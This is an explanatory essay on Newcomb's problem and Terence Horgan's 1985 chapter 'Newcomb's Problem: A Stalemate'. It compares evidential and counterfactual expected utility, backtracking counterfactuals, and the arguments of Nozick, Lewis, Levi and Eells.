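# Terence Horgan's "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate" and the two kinds of expected utility

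## What is Newcomb's problem, and why do two expected utilities disagree about it?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses when the outcome is uncertain. Two rules of choice that usually agree give opposite answers to it. The physicist William Newcomb invented the problem, and Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In 1981 the philosopher Terence Horgan defended one of the two answers. Four years later, in "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate", he replied to his critics but conceded that neither side can refute the other.

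A chooser faces an open box with $1,000 in it and a closed box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. He may take only the closed box (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast what he would do. It put the million in the closed box if it foresaw one-boxing and left the box empty if it foresaw two-boxing. The chooser knows all of this. Nozick specified in a 1974 restatement, printed in Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, that the predictor also leaves the box empty if it foresees that the chooser will let a random event decide, so that he can't get around the prediction by randomizing.

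| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing (million in the box) | Predictor foresaw two-boxing (box empty) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

### The predictor's record and the argument from dominance

The case for one-boxing starts from the predictor's record, which makes it almost certain that the predictor has foreseen whatever the chooser is about to do. Two-boxers therefore nearly always find the closed box empty and leave with $1,000, while one-boxers nearly always leave with the million. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, recounts details that Nozick added to sharpen this case. Everyone who has taken only the closed box so far has become a millionaire, and everyone who reasoned their way to both boxes got $1,000. Both a bystander and the next two-boxer himself could sensibly bet, at high odds, that the two-boxer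 will get only $1,000.

The argument for two-boxing is that, whatever the predictor's record, the million is already in the closed box or it is not, and nothing the chooser does now will change that. If the million is there, two-boxing brings $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. If it is not, two-boxing brings $1,000 rather than nothing, so it pays $1,000 more in either case. Nozick also imagined that the closed box has a transparent far side, where a third person sits and can see whether the million is inside. Whatever that person sees, he hopes the chooser will take both boxes.

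Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973, and Nozick went through the readers' replies. Of the first 148 letters from people who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one-boxing and 37 favoured two-boxing. The other 22 proposed some form of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible or contradictory. Many one-boxers took the second argument for an attempt to outwit the predictor. Nozick thought this too simple, because the two-boxer expects to get $1,000 and still thinks that taking both boxes is best.

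Decision theorists call the second argument a dominance argument. One act dominates another if it is better in every state of the world, and the principle of dominance favours the dominating act, provided that the act does not affect the state. Fusco, in *The Gibbard-Harper Collapse Lemma for Counterfactual Decision Theory*, illustrates why this proviso matters with a student who can study or go to a party on the night before a test. She would enjoy the party more than studying whether she passes or fails, so partying is better in both states. But it would be silly to conclude that she should party, because studying makes her more likely to pass, and passing is worth more to her than the party.

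One-boxers can make a similar complaint about the closed box, which is far more likely to contain the million given that the chooser one-boxes. They can also draw the table differently. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) sets out the same payoffs with one column for a correct predictor and one for a mistaken predictor. One-boxing then yields $1,000,000 or nothing, and two-boxing yields $1,000 or $1,001,000, so neither act is better in both columns.

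Nozick had considered a rule that would settle the problem in favor of one-boxing, which was to use dominance only when the probability of each state is the same whichever act one performs. He rejected it because of a case in which a man knows that one of two men was his father. One of them died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for that disease also makes people inclined to scholarship. The son must choose between an academic career and professional baseball, and he mildly prefers the academic life whether or not he carries the gene. In the figures Craig reports, the academic life is worth −20 to him with the disease and 100 without it, and baseball is worth −25 with the disease and 95 without it.

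Suppose the gene is 90% likely given that he becomes an academic and 10% likely given that he plays baseball. Weighted by those probabilities, the academic life has an expected utility of −8 and baseball 83. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to give up scholarship on such grounds, since the man's choice of career is evidence about who his father was but has no effect on it. Nozick concluded that we have a reason to set dominance aside only if an act influences the state, rather than merely changing our estimate of it.

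On the usual understanding of the problem, the closed box is like the father in that the chooser's act is strong evidence about its contents but does not influence them. Nozick did not think that this parallel settled the matter by itself. Anyone who offers such a parallel also has to explain why the parallel case is clear and Newcomb's problem is hard, since whatever makes Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide it differently.

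### Evidential expected utility

An expected utility is an average. For each act, one multiplies the value of every possible outcome by a probability and adds up the results, and the act with the highest total is the one to choose. The dispute is over which probability to use. In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used the conditional probability P(S | A), the probability of state S given that the chooser performs act A. This gives evidential expected utility, or V:

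V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × val(A & S)

Here val(A & S) is the value of performing A when S obtains, and the sum runs over all the states. V is the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted by their probability given that the chooser performs the act. Gallow, in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, describes maximizing V as giving yourself good news about the world.

Take a predictor that is right 90% of the time about one-boxers and 90% of the time about two-boxers, and let value be measured in dollars. Then:

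V(one-boxing) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(two-boxing) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

V is almost $800,000 higher for one-boxing, and it would still be higher with a much less accurate predictor. Write q for the predictor's accuracy. V is 1,000,000q for one-boxing and 1,001,000(1 − q) + 1,000q for two-boxing, which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000q. One-boxing therefore has the higher V whenever 2,000,000q is greater than 1,001,000, which means whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Many of Gardner's correspondents did this calculation and saw no further problem. The exact cutoff assumes that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last, and Nozick pointed out that it would shift for a chooser who values money differently. In the limit case, where the chooser is certain that the prediction is correct, V is $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000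 for two-boxing.

Newcomb's problem needs a predictor that is good at identifying both one-boxers and two-boxers, because a good overall record is not quite enough to justify these sums. The sums use the probability of each prediction given each act. Schmidtz and Wright note that Isaac Levi showed this does not follow from the probability of each act given the prediction. Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem, which Fusco quotes in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the difference. Stalnaker thought two-boxing was so obviously right that almost everyone would do it, so a predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always predicting two-boxing. With that predictor, a one-boxer always finds an empty box, so V is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

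### Counterfactual expected utility

In "Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility" (1978), Allan Gibbard and William Harper compared Jeffrey's expected utility, which they called V, with a second kind, which they called U. They started from the idea that a person weighing an act asks what would happen if he performed it. The answer has the form "If I did A, then S would be the case", usually written A □→ S. This is a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would be true if something else were true, whether or not it is. On the best-known account, David Lewis's, A □→ S is true if S holds in the possible worlds where A happens that are most similar to the actual world.

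The probability of a counterfactual can be very different from the matching conditional probability. Fusco illustrates this with expensive watches. Given that someone owns a Rolex, he is probably rich, since few other people buy them. But if a person of unknown means were to buy one, he would not become rich and would have less money than before.

Counterfactual expected utility, or U, puts the probability of the counterfactual where V has the conditional probability:

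U(A) = Σ P(A □→ S) × val(A & S)

U is the average value of an act's outcomes, weighted by the probability that each would result if the chooser performed the act. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow credits the formula to Stalnaker as well as to Gibbard and Harper. The rule of maximizing U is the earliest version of what philosophers now call causal decision theory, and the rule of maximizing V is evidential decision theory.

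The formula works only if there is a definite fact about what would result from each act. Gallow gives the example of a bet that costs $100 and pays $1 if a coin lands heads. Suppose there is no fact about how the coin would land if the chooser took the bet. Then "I would lose $99" and "I would lose $100" are both false, the chooser gives both probability zero, and the bet's U is zero, as if it were harmless. Lewis and others later rebuilt the theory around the chances that outcomes would have under each act. The simple formula is enough for Newcomb's problem, because the predictor has settled the contents of the closed box before the choice.

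Let p be the probability, in the chooser's own estimation, that the million is already there. If his act has no influence on the contents, then the probability that the million would be there if he one-boxed is p, and the probability that it would be there if he two-boxed is p as well. So:

U(one-boxing) = p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p

U(two-boxing) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = 1,000,000p + 1,000

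U is $1,000 higher for two-boxing than for one-boxing, whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy can change p, but p appears in both lines and cancels out. U therefore supports the same choice as the dominance argument here, and V supports the same choice as the argument from the predictor's record.

With the 90% accurate predictor, a chooser who is all but certain that he will two-box should put p at about 0.1. His U for two-boxing is then about $101,000, the same as his V, but for one-boxing his V is $900,000 and his U only about $100,000. If he is instead all but certain that he will one-box, p is about 0.9. Both averages for one-boxing are then about $900,000, but two-boxing has a V of $101,000 and a U of about $901,000. In both cases, the two averages match for the act the chooser expects to perform and differ for the one he expects to pass up, so the dispute is over what he would have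 got if he had chosen otherwise.

William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, made a related complaint. He argued that one-boxers compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take two, when they ought to compare what a given individual would get from each choice. A one-boxer can reply that the individual has no reason to think himself an exception to the averages. Schmidtz and Wright give some weight to both arguments. If all they knew was that one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers roughly $100,000, they would take one box, because they could not rule out that the choice influences the prediction. If the closed box became transparent, they would take both. That is sensible advice for someone unsure whether the choice influences the prediction, but it does not help someone who is sure it has no influence and still expects the predictor to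 be right.

The U sum also depends on a particular reading of the counterfactuals. When the chooser asks what would happen if he took the other option, he must hold the contents of the closed box fixed and change only his own act. Horgan's first paper on the problem challenged that reading.

### Horgan's papers on the problem

That paper, "Counterfactuals and Newcomb's Problem", appeared in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1981. Campbell and Sowden reprinted it in *Paradoxes of Rationality and Cooperation* (1985), directly after the essays by Nozick and by Gibbard and Harper. The same anthology included a new chapter by Horgan, "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate", which starts on page 223 and ends before page 234. A third paper, "Newcomb's Problem Revisited", appeared in *The Harvard Review of Philosophy* in 2015, according to the bibliography in Philosophie.ch's *Terence E. Horgan*. Horgan's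 *Essays on Paradoxes* (2017) opens with all three papers in order of publication.

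## How did Horgan argue in 1981 that one box is the right choice?

Horgan started from David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, which judges them by the possible worlds most similar to the actual one. Which worlds are most similar depends on which features of the actual world one keeps fixed, and Lewis thought that this varies with context. In *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, Lewis (1979) gives the example of whether Caesar, had he been in command in Korea, would have used the atom bomb or catapults. Someone who keeps the weapons of the Korean War fixed will say the bomb, while someone who keeps Caesar's knowledge of warfare fixed will say catapults. Lewis held that either answer can be right, though not both together.

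Lewis called a way of settling such questions a resolution of vagueness. People who ask what would happen if the present were different normally keep the past as it was, which is the standard resolution. But Lewis also described an everyday case in which they don't. Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday, and Jack is still furious, so if Jim asked him for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after such a quarrel, so if he asked, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack would help him.

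The second line of thought uses a backtracking resolution, because it reasons from a change in the present to a change in the past. Lewis thought this reasoning was correct while that resolution was in force, but said that people soon slip back into the standard one. If someone asks whether Jim is losing anything through his pride, the natural answer is no, since Jack would refuse him anyway.

Lewis also worked out what makes a world close under the standard resolution. Pruss (2002), in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*, quotes his ranking. Avoiding large, widespread violations of the laws of nature matters most, and keeping as much of history as possible exactly the same comes second. Avoiding small, local violations comes third, and approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Lewis's test case was a world where Nixon pressed the nuclear button. The closest such world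 matches ours exactly until shortly before he presses it. Then a few extra neurons fire in his brain, in violation of our world's laws, and he presses the button.

Newcomb's problem works the same way under this ranking. Suppose the chooser is going to one-box and the predictor has foreseen it. The closest world where he two-boxes is identical to the actual world until just before the choice, when a few neurons fire differently. The predictor made its forecast long before that, so the million is still there and he gets $1,001,000. In that world, the predictor is wrong. *Two-boxing is irrational* points out the odd consequence that even if the predictor is in fact always right, either "If I one-boxed, it would have foreseen that" or "If I two-boxed, it would have foreseen that" must be false. The essay expresses doubt that English requires such a strict reading of these sentences.

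Lewis's ranking can't settle whether they should. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis says that we have to use what we already know about which counterfactuals are true to find the right similarity relation, "not the other way around". He adds in a postscript that no single precise relation governs all counterfactuals. So the ranking can't give independent support to someone who doubts that he would have got $1,001,000 by two-boxing. Lewis himself had no such doubt. According to Craig, Lewis denied that Newcomb's problem calls for backtracking, because whether the chooser gets the million is causally independent of what he does now.

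### Counterfactual expected utility on the two resolutions

Under the standard resolution, the million is equally likely to be there whichever act the chooser considers, so U is $1,000 higher for two-boxing. The backtracking resolution holds fixed whether the predictor is correct, instead of what is in the box. If the predictor is right, the million would be there if the chooser one-boxed and would not be there if he two-boxed. If it is wrong, the reverse holds. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time about each act, the probability that the million would be there is 0.9 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. V uses the same probabilities, so U now equals V, at $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. The formula for U can support either choice, depending on how the chooser reads its counterfactuals, so a one-boxer can accept it without changing his choice.

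Craig describes Horgan's version of backtracking in slightly stronger terms, as giving top priority to the predictor's accuracy. Taken literally, this means the predictor would have been right about the act the chooser passes up, even if it is wrong about the act he performs. Someone sure that he will two-box then has a U of $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. For someone sure that he will one-box, the figures are $900,000 and $1,000. One-boxing still has the higher U in both cases, so the difference doesn't affect Horgan's conclusion.

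In the limit case, both versions give $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Horgan later distinguished this case from the ordinary one in premises quoted by the blogger thiagovscoelho (2025) in *against newcomb*. In the limit case the chooser knows that he will act as predicted, while in the ordinary case he knows only that this is extremely probable. The choice of resolution matters even in the limit case, because a predictor that is certainly right could still have been wrong. Craig contrasts such a predictor with a God who cannot err. No possible world contains a mistake by this God, so even the standard resolution favours one-boxing.

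Horgan's use of backtracking counterfactuals doesn't commit him to saying that the choice causes the earlier prediction, though a common complaint is that one-boxing makes sense only if it does. Lewis analysed causation in terms of counterfactuals under the standard resolution, so a backtracking counterfactual can be true without backward causation. But this also gives two-boxers a reason to ask why a chooser should care about such counterfactuals. In *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, Carlson (1998) discusses John Martin Fischer's view that a two-boxer can accept them and still rely on dominance, but thinks that Fischer's argument fails.

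One could try to derive the backtracking counterfactuals from the description of the problem alone. Dorst (2013), in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, argues that a chooser can't be confident that the predictor is right about him while also thinking that it is often wrong in nearby possible worlds, because for all he knows he is in one of those worlds. Dorst then supposes that the predictor is right in all nearby worlds. If the four payoffs, from $0 to $1,001,000, are worth 0, 10, 100 and 101, U is then 100 for one-boxing and 10 for two-boxing.

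The argument's weak point is its use of "nearby". Under the standard resolution, in the closest world where the chooser acts differently, a last-moment change in his brain makes the predictor wrong. He can be confident that the actual world is not like that and still use such a world to judge what would happen if he acted differently. Dorst acknowledges assuming that the worlds a chooser can't rule out are largely the same as the nearby ones. A two-boxer need not grant this, so the choice between the two resolutions still needs a separate argument.

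### The meta-level argument

Horgan's argument for backtracking is a meta-level argument, meaning that it concerns which reading of the counterfactuals a chooser should use. In Craig's account of it, the steps are roughly these:

1. The chooser is nearly certain that the actual world is one in which the predictor has foreseen his act correctly.
2. He is nearly certain of this independently of any beliefs about which act he will perform.
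3. So he should disregard worlds in which the predictor errs when he makes his decision.
4. Under the backtracking resolution, the closest one-boxing world and the closest two-boxing world are both worlds in which the predictor is right. Under the standard resolution, the predictor errs in one of the two.
5. So he should use the backtracking resolution, and U then favours one-boxing.

Step 2 is needed because a chooser can't disregard every world he thinks is not actual. A man who is certain he won't walk into traffic still has to consider what would happen if he did, since that is part of his reason for staying on the pavement. His certainty depends on a belief about his own act, and he has to set that belief aside while he decides. But the player's confidence in the predictor comes from its record, so he can keep that confidence while he considers either act.

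Step 3 is easiest to accept in the limit case, where the chooser gives no probability to a mistake. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, he would be ignoring a one-in-ten possibility, which is often reckless. It does no harm here, because the sums above include the predictor's mistakes and still favour one-boxing by almost $800,000. So the chooser doesn't have to ignore a fallible predictor's mistakes, as long as he gives them the same small probability under both acts.

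Horgan thought that two-boxers had no comparable argument for the standard resolution. They can argue that the chooser would get $1,000 more by two-boxing, whether or not the million is there, but this is true only if the contents of the box would be the same whichever act he chose. That assumption is the standard resolution itself. Horgan's first two steps, by contrast, are about the chooser's beliefs and his evidence for them, and anyone can accept these steps before choosing a resolution. Step 3 is more open to dispute because it is a claim about how a person ought to decide. In 1985 Horgan conceded that two-boxers could consistently reject a demand of this kind.

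### Levi's and Campbell's objections

Isaac Levi accused Horgan of confusing the probability of an act given the prediction with the probability of the prediction given the act. An example with one million players shows how much these can differ. The predictor foresees that only 10 will one-box, and 9 of them do. It foresees that the other 999,990 will two-box, and 899,991 of them do.

| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing | Total |
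| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-boxers | 9 | 99,999 | 100,008 |
| Two-boxers | 1 | 899,991 | 899,992 |

Although each kind of prediction is right 90% of the time, someone who computes V should two-box here. Only 9 of the 100,008 one-boxers find the million, so V for one-boxing is about $90. Every two-boxer gets $1,000, and one of them also finds the million, so V for two-boxing is about $1,001.

The example is also a problem for the meta-level argument. A player in this group can be 90% sure that the predictor is right about him without relying on any belief about what he will do. If he then disregards the worlds in which it errs, he will one-box and almost certainly get nothing. With more accurate predictions and rarer one-box predictions, he could be nearly certain in advance and still make the same mistake. His confidence before he considers his own act is therefore not enough. The predictor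 must also be likely to be right both given that he one-boxes and given that he two-boxes.

Craig reports that Horgan made this explicit in a 1985 reply. Horgan conceded that the usual statement of the problem gives only the probability of each act given the prediction. But he had taken the problem to include three further conditions: almost everyone who one-boxed in the past got $1,000,000, almost everyone who two-boxed got $1,000, and the chooser knows both facts. He thought this was the natural reading, since the two arguments conflict only if these conditions hold. He allowed that there might be no fact about whether the problem already included them, and wrote, "I hereby stipulate that the conditions are included".

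This seems a complete answer to Levi. Levi agreed that one-boxing would be right if the predictor had probably foreseen whichever act the chooser performed. He objected that the standard description doesn't guarantee this, and he thought neither choice was rationally better until someone supplied the missing probabilities. Horgan supplied them, and he stayed close to the original problem, since Nozick had already described the earlier players' winnings in much the same way.

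Richmond Campbell, one of the editors of the 1985 anthology, objected to the stipulation. He argued that the problem is too indeterminate without it to support either principle of choice, but that adding it gives the problem so much structure that people merely apply the principle they already hold. Their verdicts therefore can't be an intuitive test of that principle.

Craig replied that, even with the stipulation, one-boxing still depends on Horgan's argument about the counterfactuals. This seems right, because the stipulation gives one-boxing the higher V but doesn't settle which resolution of the counterfactuals to use, and the value of U depends on that choice. Lewis, Gibbard and Harper could accept every figure in the stipulated problem and still two-box. Campbell does have a point against someone who cites only a feeling that one-boxing is right as evidence for maximizing V, since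 the feeling may come from calculating V. Horgan needed more than that feeling, so he offered a separate argument for backtracking.

### Eells's charge of circularity

Ellery Eells argued that the meta-level argument is as circular as the two-boxers' appeal to their own counterfactuals. Horgan's chooser is nearly certain that the predictor is right, independently of what he believes about his own act. Eells took this to mean that the predictor would be right whichever act the chooser performed, a counterfactual that is true only under the backtracking resolution. On this reading, Horgan assumed in step 2 what he was trying to prove.

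Horgan answered that he meant a different kind of independence. The chooser has premises that make it highly probable that he will get either $1,000,000 or $1,000, and none of them is about how likely he is to one-box or to two-box. This kind of independence concerns where his confidence comes from and involves no counterfactual, so step 2 is not circular. But step 3 still needs a further justification, because the fact that his evidence doesn't depend on beliefs about the act doesn't entitle him to keep the conclusion fixed when he asks what each act would bring.

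Nozick's case of the son who may have a hereditary disease shows the gap. Suppose that almost everyone in the son's position who becomes an academic has the gene, and that almost everyone who plays baseball doesn't. He can be nearly certain that his career will match his gene without having any belief about which career he will choose. If he disregards the worlds in which they don't match, his options are an academic life with the disease and a healthy life in baseball. He should then play baseball, the conclusion Nozick rejected.

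Horgan's defender must either accept that result or find a difference between the cases. One possible difference is that the son already knows how much he likes scholarship. He may be able to learn as much about the gene from that liking as from his choice of career, in which case the choice gives him no further evidence. thiagovscoelho describes José Luis Bermúdez using this reply, known as the tickle defence, against supposed real-life Newcomb problems. It would explain why the son can ignore the statistics while the player can't, but it works only if the gene affects the son's choice entirely through a liking he can detect.

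Eells also tried to strengthen the two-box argument. He proposed a C-resolution, under which the closest world where the chooser performs an act may differ from the actual world only in ways that the act causes. If the predictor has foreseen two-boxing, the million could be in the box in the closest one-boxing world only if one-boxing caused an earlier event. Anyone who rules out backward causation must then two-box.

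Horgan replied that this is another proposal about which resolution to use, not a meta-level argument for using it. Craig agrees, and asks why one thing can depend counterfactually on another only if the other causes it. Dorst gives an example of such dependence without causation. If someone's only chance ever to go to the zoo is today, then whether he was, a year ago, a year away from going to the zoo depends on what he does today. But his going today doesn't cause anything to have happened last year. The example is of limited help to one-boxers, because being a year away from a zoo visit is only a way of describing the later visit, while the million is a separate thing that was or wasn't in the box before the chooser did anything.

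Taken strictly, the C-resolution is also too narrow. For the chooser to act differently, something must first go differently in his brain, and his act doesn't cause that. Lewis allowed for this with a short transition period before the supposed event. He pointed out that otherwise a match a foot away from the striking surface would have to cross the gap in no time. Eells could allow a similar transition without changing the prediction, which the predictor made long before. With that repair, his proposal gives two-boxers a clear rule, but he would still have to explain why a chooser should consider only the differences his act would cause. The natural explanation is that people act to bring things about. A one-boxer can accept this for ordinary choices but deny that it settles this one.

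## Why did Horgan conclude in 1985 that neither side can refute the other?

In "Newcomb's Problem: A Stalemate", Horgan answered Levi and Eells and went on defending one-boxing, but he no longer thought that his meta-level argument could settle the dispute. In Craig's report of the chapter, the concession runs roughly like this:

1. The one-boxer defends the backtracking resolution with a norm about which worlds to disregard, and the norm doesn't mention counterfactuals.
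2. The two-boxer defends the standard resolution by saying that he would get $1,000 more by taking both boxes.
3. The one-boxer objects that this is circular, because the claim is true only under the standard resolution.
4. The two-boxer admits it. He grants that his norm for reading counterfactuals is equivalent to "take both boxes", and says that he holds both to be true.
5. The one-boxer insists on a defence that avoids counterfactuals. But this demand is another norm, and the two-boxer can reject it without contradicting anything else he believes.

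A charge of circularity works against someone who claims to have derived his conclusion from something more basic, and by the fourth step the two-boxer no longer claims this. His argument is no better than before, but he does not contradict himself. He also cannot show that the one-boxer does. He can object that the one-boxer passes up $1,000, but that is true only if the million would still have been there had the one-boxer taken both boxes, which the one-boxer denies.

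With the 90% accurate predictor, both sides can agree that one-boxing has the higher V, by $799,000, and that two-boxing has the higher U under the standard resolution, by $1,000. They don't have to argue about the meaning of English conditionals either, since *Two-boxing is irrational* allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate that the conditional in their definition of U doesn't backtrack. The two sides still disagree about which quantity a rational person should maximize, and each side's choice maximizes the quantity it favors.

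The $799,000 gap is larger than the $1,000 gap, but this would not persuade a convinced two-boxer. He regards the $799,000 as a difference between two pieces of news, not as money he could gain or lose by choosing. Comparing the sizes of the gaps would be sensible for someone who is unsure which quantity matters and wants to hedge.

Craig quotes Horgan's phrase "hopeless stalemate". Some readers may also want to call U and V incommensurable, since no neutral measure ranks them, but this is best treated as their own interpretation because the word does not appear in the passages Craig quotes.

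### Consistency, persuasion and truth

Horgan's argument shows that a two-boxer can hold his position without inconsistency. A one-boxer might still persuade him, because people with consistent views change their minds all the time, often because of an example. One side may also be correct. If one person believes that the number of stars is even and another believes that it is odd, one of them is right, even though both beliefs are consistent and neither person can refute the other.

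*Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) makes the stronger claim that one-boxers and two-boxers are both rational and start from opposite assumptions about the counterfactuals. The two-boxers' assumption resembles the one behind the Nash equilibrium, game theory's standard solution concept, in which each player looks for a better strategy while the other players' strategies are held fixed. Starting from opposite assumptions is a reasonable way to build two theories of games. But if both choices are rational in Newcomb's problem, nobody who faces it makes a mistake, and a deadlock in argument can't establish that by itself. Horgan later argued that the standards of practical rationality can conflict with one another, which also goes beyond the 1985 concession.

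*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus, but argues that causal decision theory gives the correct answer in every version of the problem that one can describe concretely. A moderately good predictor needs no fantastic powers, and a chooser facing one should two-box. A nearly perfect predictor, the paper argues, would have to simulate the chooser's thoughts, and then causal decision theory itself recommends one-boxing. The usual reason is that the chooser might be the simulated person, whose choice helps determine what goes into the box. If this is right, the two sides disagree in fewer cases. But Horgan's two-boxer is certain that his act has no influence on the contents, so his dispute with the one-boxer remains wherever a predictor works without simulating the chooser.

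### Which outcomes can the chooser bring about?

Horgan also put the dispute in terms of power, using the limit case. Both sides accept that the agent should choose the act that leads to the best outcome within his power. They disagree about which outcomes are within the agent's power.

The two-boxer reasons from the contents of the opaque box. If it contains the million, the chooser has the power to get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking only the opaque one. If it is empty, he has the power to get $1,000 by taking both or nothing by taking one. He doesn't know which pair of outcomes he faces, but two-boxing is better in each.

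The one-boxer starts from the chooser's knowledge that he will either take both boxes and get $1,000 or take one and get $1,000,000. This follows without any premises about which act he will perform or how likely either act is. The one-boxer infers that the chooser lacks the power to falsify the prediction. Since the chooser does have the power to take both boxes or just one, the outcomes open to him are $1,000 and $1,000,000, so he should take one box.

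| Outcome | Two-boxer's view, if the million is there | Two-boxer's view, if the box is empty | One-boxer's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Take both, get $1,001,000 | within his power | not within his power | not within his power |
| Take one, get $1,000,000 | within his power | not within his power | within his power |
| Take both, get $1,000 | not within his power | within his power | within his power |
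| Take one, get $0 | not within his power | within his power | not within his power |

The one-boxer's inference from "I will not falsify the prediction" to "I lack the power to falsify it" is doubtful. A dinner guest may know that he won't insult his host, even though he could. Horgan's version avoids this example, because the guest's knowledge, unlike the chooser's, is about his own act. But it isn't clear why the source of someone's knowledge should affect what he is able to do. Craig, a one-boxer, relies on the same distinction between "won't" and "couldn't" when he defends free will. He holds that God's foreknowledge of what I will choose implies only that I won't choose otherwise, not that I couldn't. A two-boxer can say the same about the predictor, which, unlike Craig's God, could have been wrong.

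The two-boxer's argument also has an awkward step. When the million is there, the two-boxer says the chooser has the power to get $1,001,000, even though the chooser is certain that he won't get it. The natural way to explain this power is to say that the chooser would get $1,001,000 if he took both boxes. But that is a counterfactual under the standard resolution, which the one-boxer has already rejected. Horgan saw no way to avoid a stalemate here either.

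### The condemned prisoner

To make the one-boxer's idea of power more vivid, he then described a hungry prisoner who will be executed tomorrow. The open box contains a delicious meal, which the prisoner may eat at once if he takes both boxes. If the predictor foresaw that he would take only the closed box, it put a note in that box that will make the authorities cancel the execution and release him. If it foresaw that he would take both, it left the closed box empty. The prisoner knows all this and is completely certain that the prediction is correct.

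He knows that he will die if he takes both boxes and go free if he takes only the closed one. Horgan thought that anyone in this position would be strongly inclined to feel that he could choose his fate, even though his choice does not causally influence the note. He guessed that most two-boxers would give up the meal and complain afterwards that they had missed it for nothing.

The case has the same structure as the original problem, with a meal in place of the $1,000 and a life in place of the million. Whether or not the note is there, the prisoner gets one more meal by taking both boxes. So the case gives a two-boxer who accepts that reasoning about dollars no new premise for rejecting it here. If Horgan's guess is right, that is still some evidence, because philosophers test theories of choice against firm judgments about cases.

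It is weak evidence, since a two-boxer could give up the meal without abandoning his theory. He might slightly suspect that his choice does influence the contents. In the original problem, a 0.1% chance of this is enough to make the two acts equal in U, because one-boxing then has one chance in a thousand of producing the million. If the prisoner values his life a million times as much as the meal, one chance in a million is enough. Horgan stipulated that there is no influence, but a reader who imagines himself in the cell may not feel certain of this.

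One can also change the amounts to make one-boxing less appealing. Suppose the open box holds $999,999 and we keep the limit case. V is still higher for one-boxing, but only by a dollar, and a one-boxer must give up the $999,999 in the open box. Many people who would save the prisoner would hesitate here. Each theory gives the same verdict in both cases, so intuitions that change with the amounts are a poor guide to which theory is right.

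### Lewis on the one-boxers' winnings

The two sides lack a neutral measure, and two-boxers don't accept money as one, even though one-boxers usually leave with far more of it. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), four years before Horgan's concession, Lewis answered the taunt that two-boxers end up poorer. He replied that the "riches were reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there were no millions in their boxes when they chose.

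Lewis had hoped that one-boxers could accept the general moral that a good enough predictor can arrange for irrational people to get rich, whatever rationality turns out to be. He decided that they could consistently deny it. To see why, suppose the predictor announces a new policy of leaving a million dollars if and only if it foresees the choice with the lower V. If the two choices are tied, it doesn't leave the million. With $1,000 still in the open box, one-boxing has the higher V when the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001.

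If one-boxing has the lower V, the predictor rewards one-boxers, so the million is almost certain given one-boxing and almost impossible given two-boxing. But then one-boxing has the higher V, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises, with the acts reversed, if two-boxing has the lower V. If the two acts tie, the predictor never leaves the million, so its probability is near zero for both acts and two-boxing has the higher V by $1,000. The new policy is therefore impossible, because once a chooser expects a large enough reward for an act, that act has the higher V. No one who maximizes V can foresee that doing so in that choice will make him lose out on average, whereas someone who maximizes U in Newcomb's problem does foresee this.

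One-boxers can treat their larger winnings as an advantage of their theory. Lewis disagreed but admitted that he couldn't prove them wrong, and wrote, "So it's a standoff." His concession is narrower than Horgan's, because he granted only that neither side can use the winnings to prove anything to a committed opponent. He still thought that two-boxing was the rational choice.

Later two-boxers have tried to explain why one-boxers' winnings don't show that one-boxing is rational. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, has a fictional two-boxer conclude that the sign of rationality is creating wealth in the long run, not having it. On this view, a one-boxer who finds the million hasn't created it. He can answer that, on his reading of the counterfactuals,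 he wouldn't have had it if he had two-boxed, so the two sides still disagree about how to read the counterfactuals.

Weatherson's *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (2024) gives a more direct reason to distrust the winnings. It describes a game in which evidential decision theory foreseeably earns less than one version of causal decision theory. A chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A predictor that has foreseen his strategy, but has not seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, Up is clearly better. After tails, evidential theory recommends Down, which almost certainly yields 44, while Up has an expected payoff of 34.

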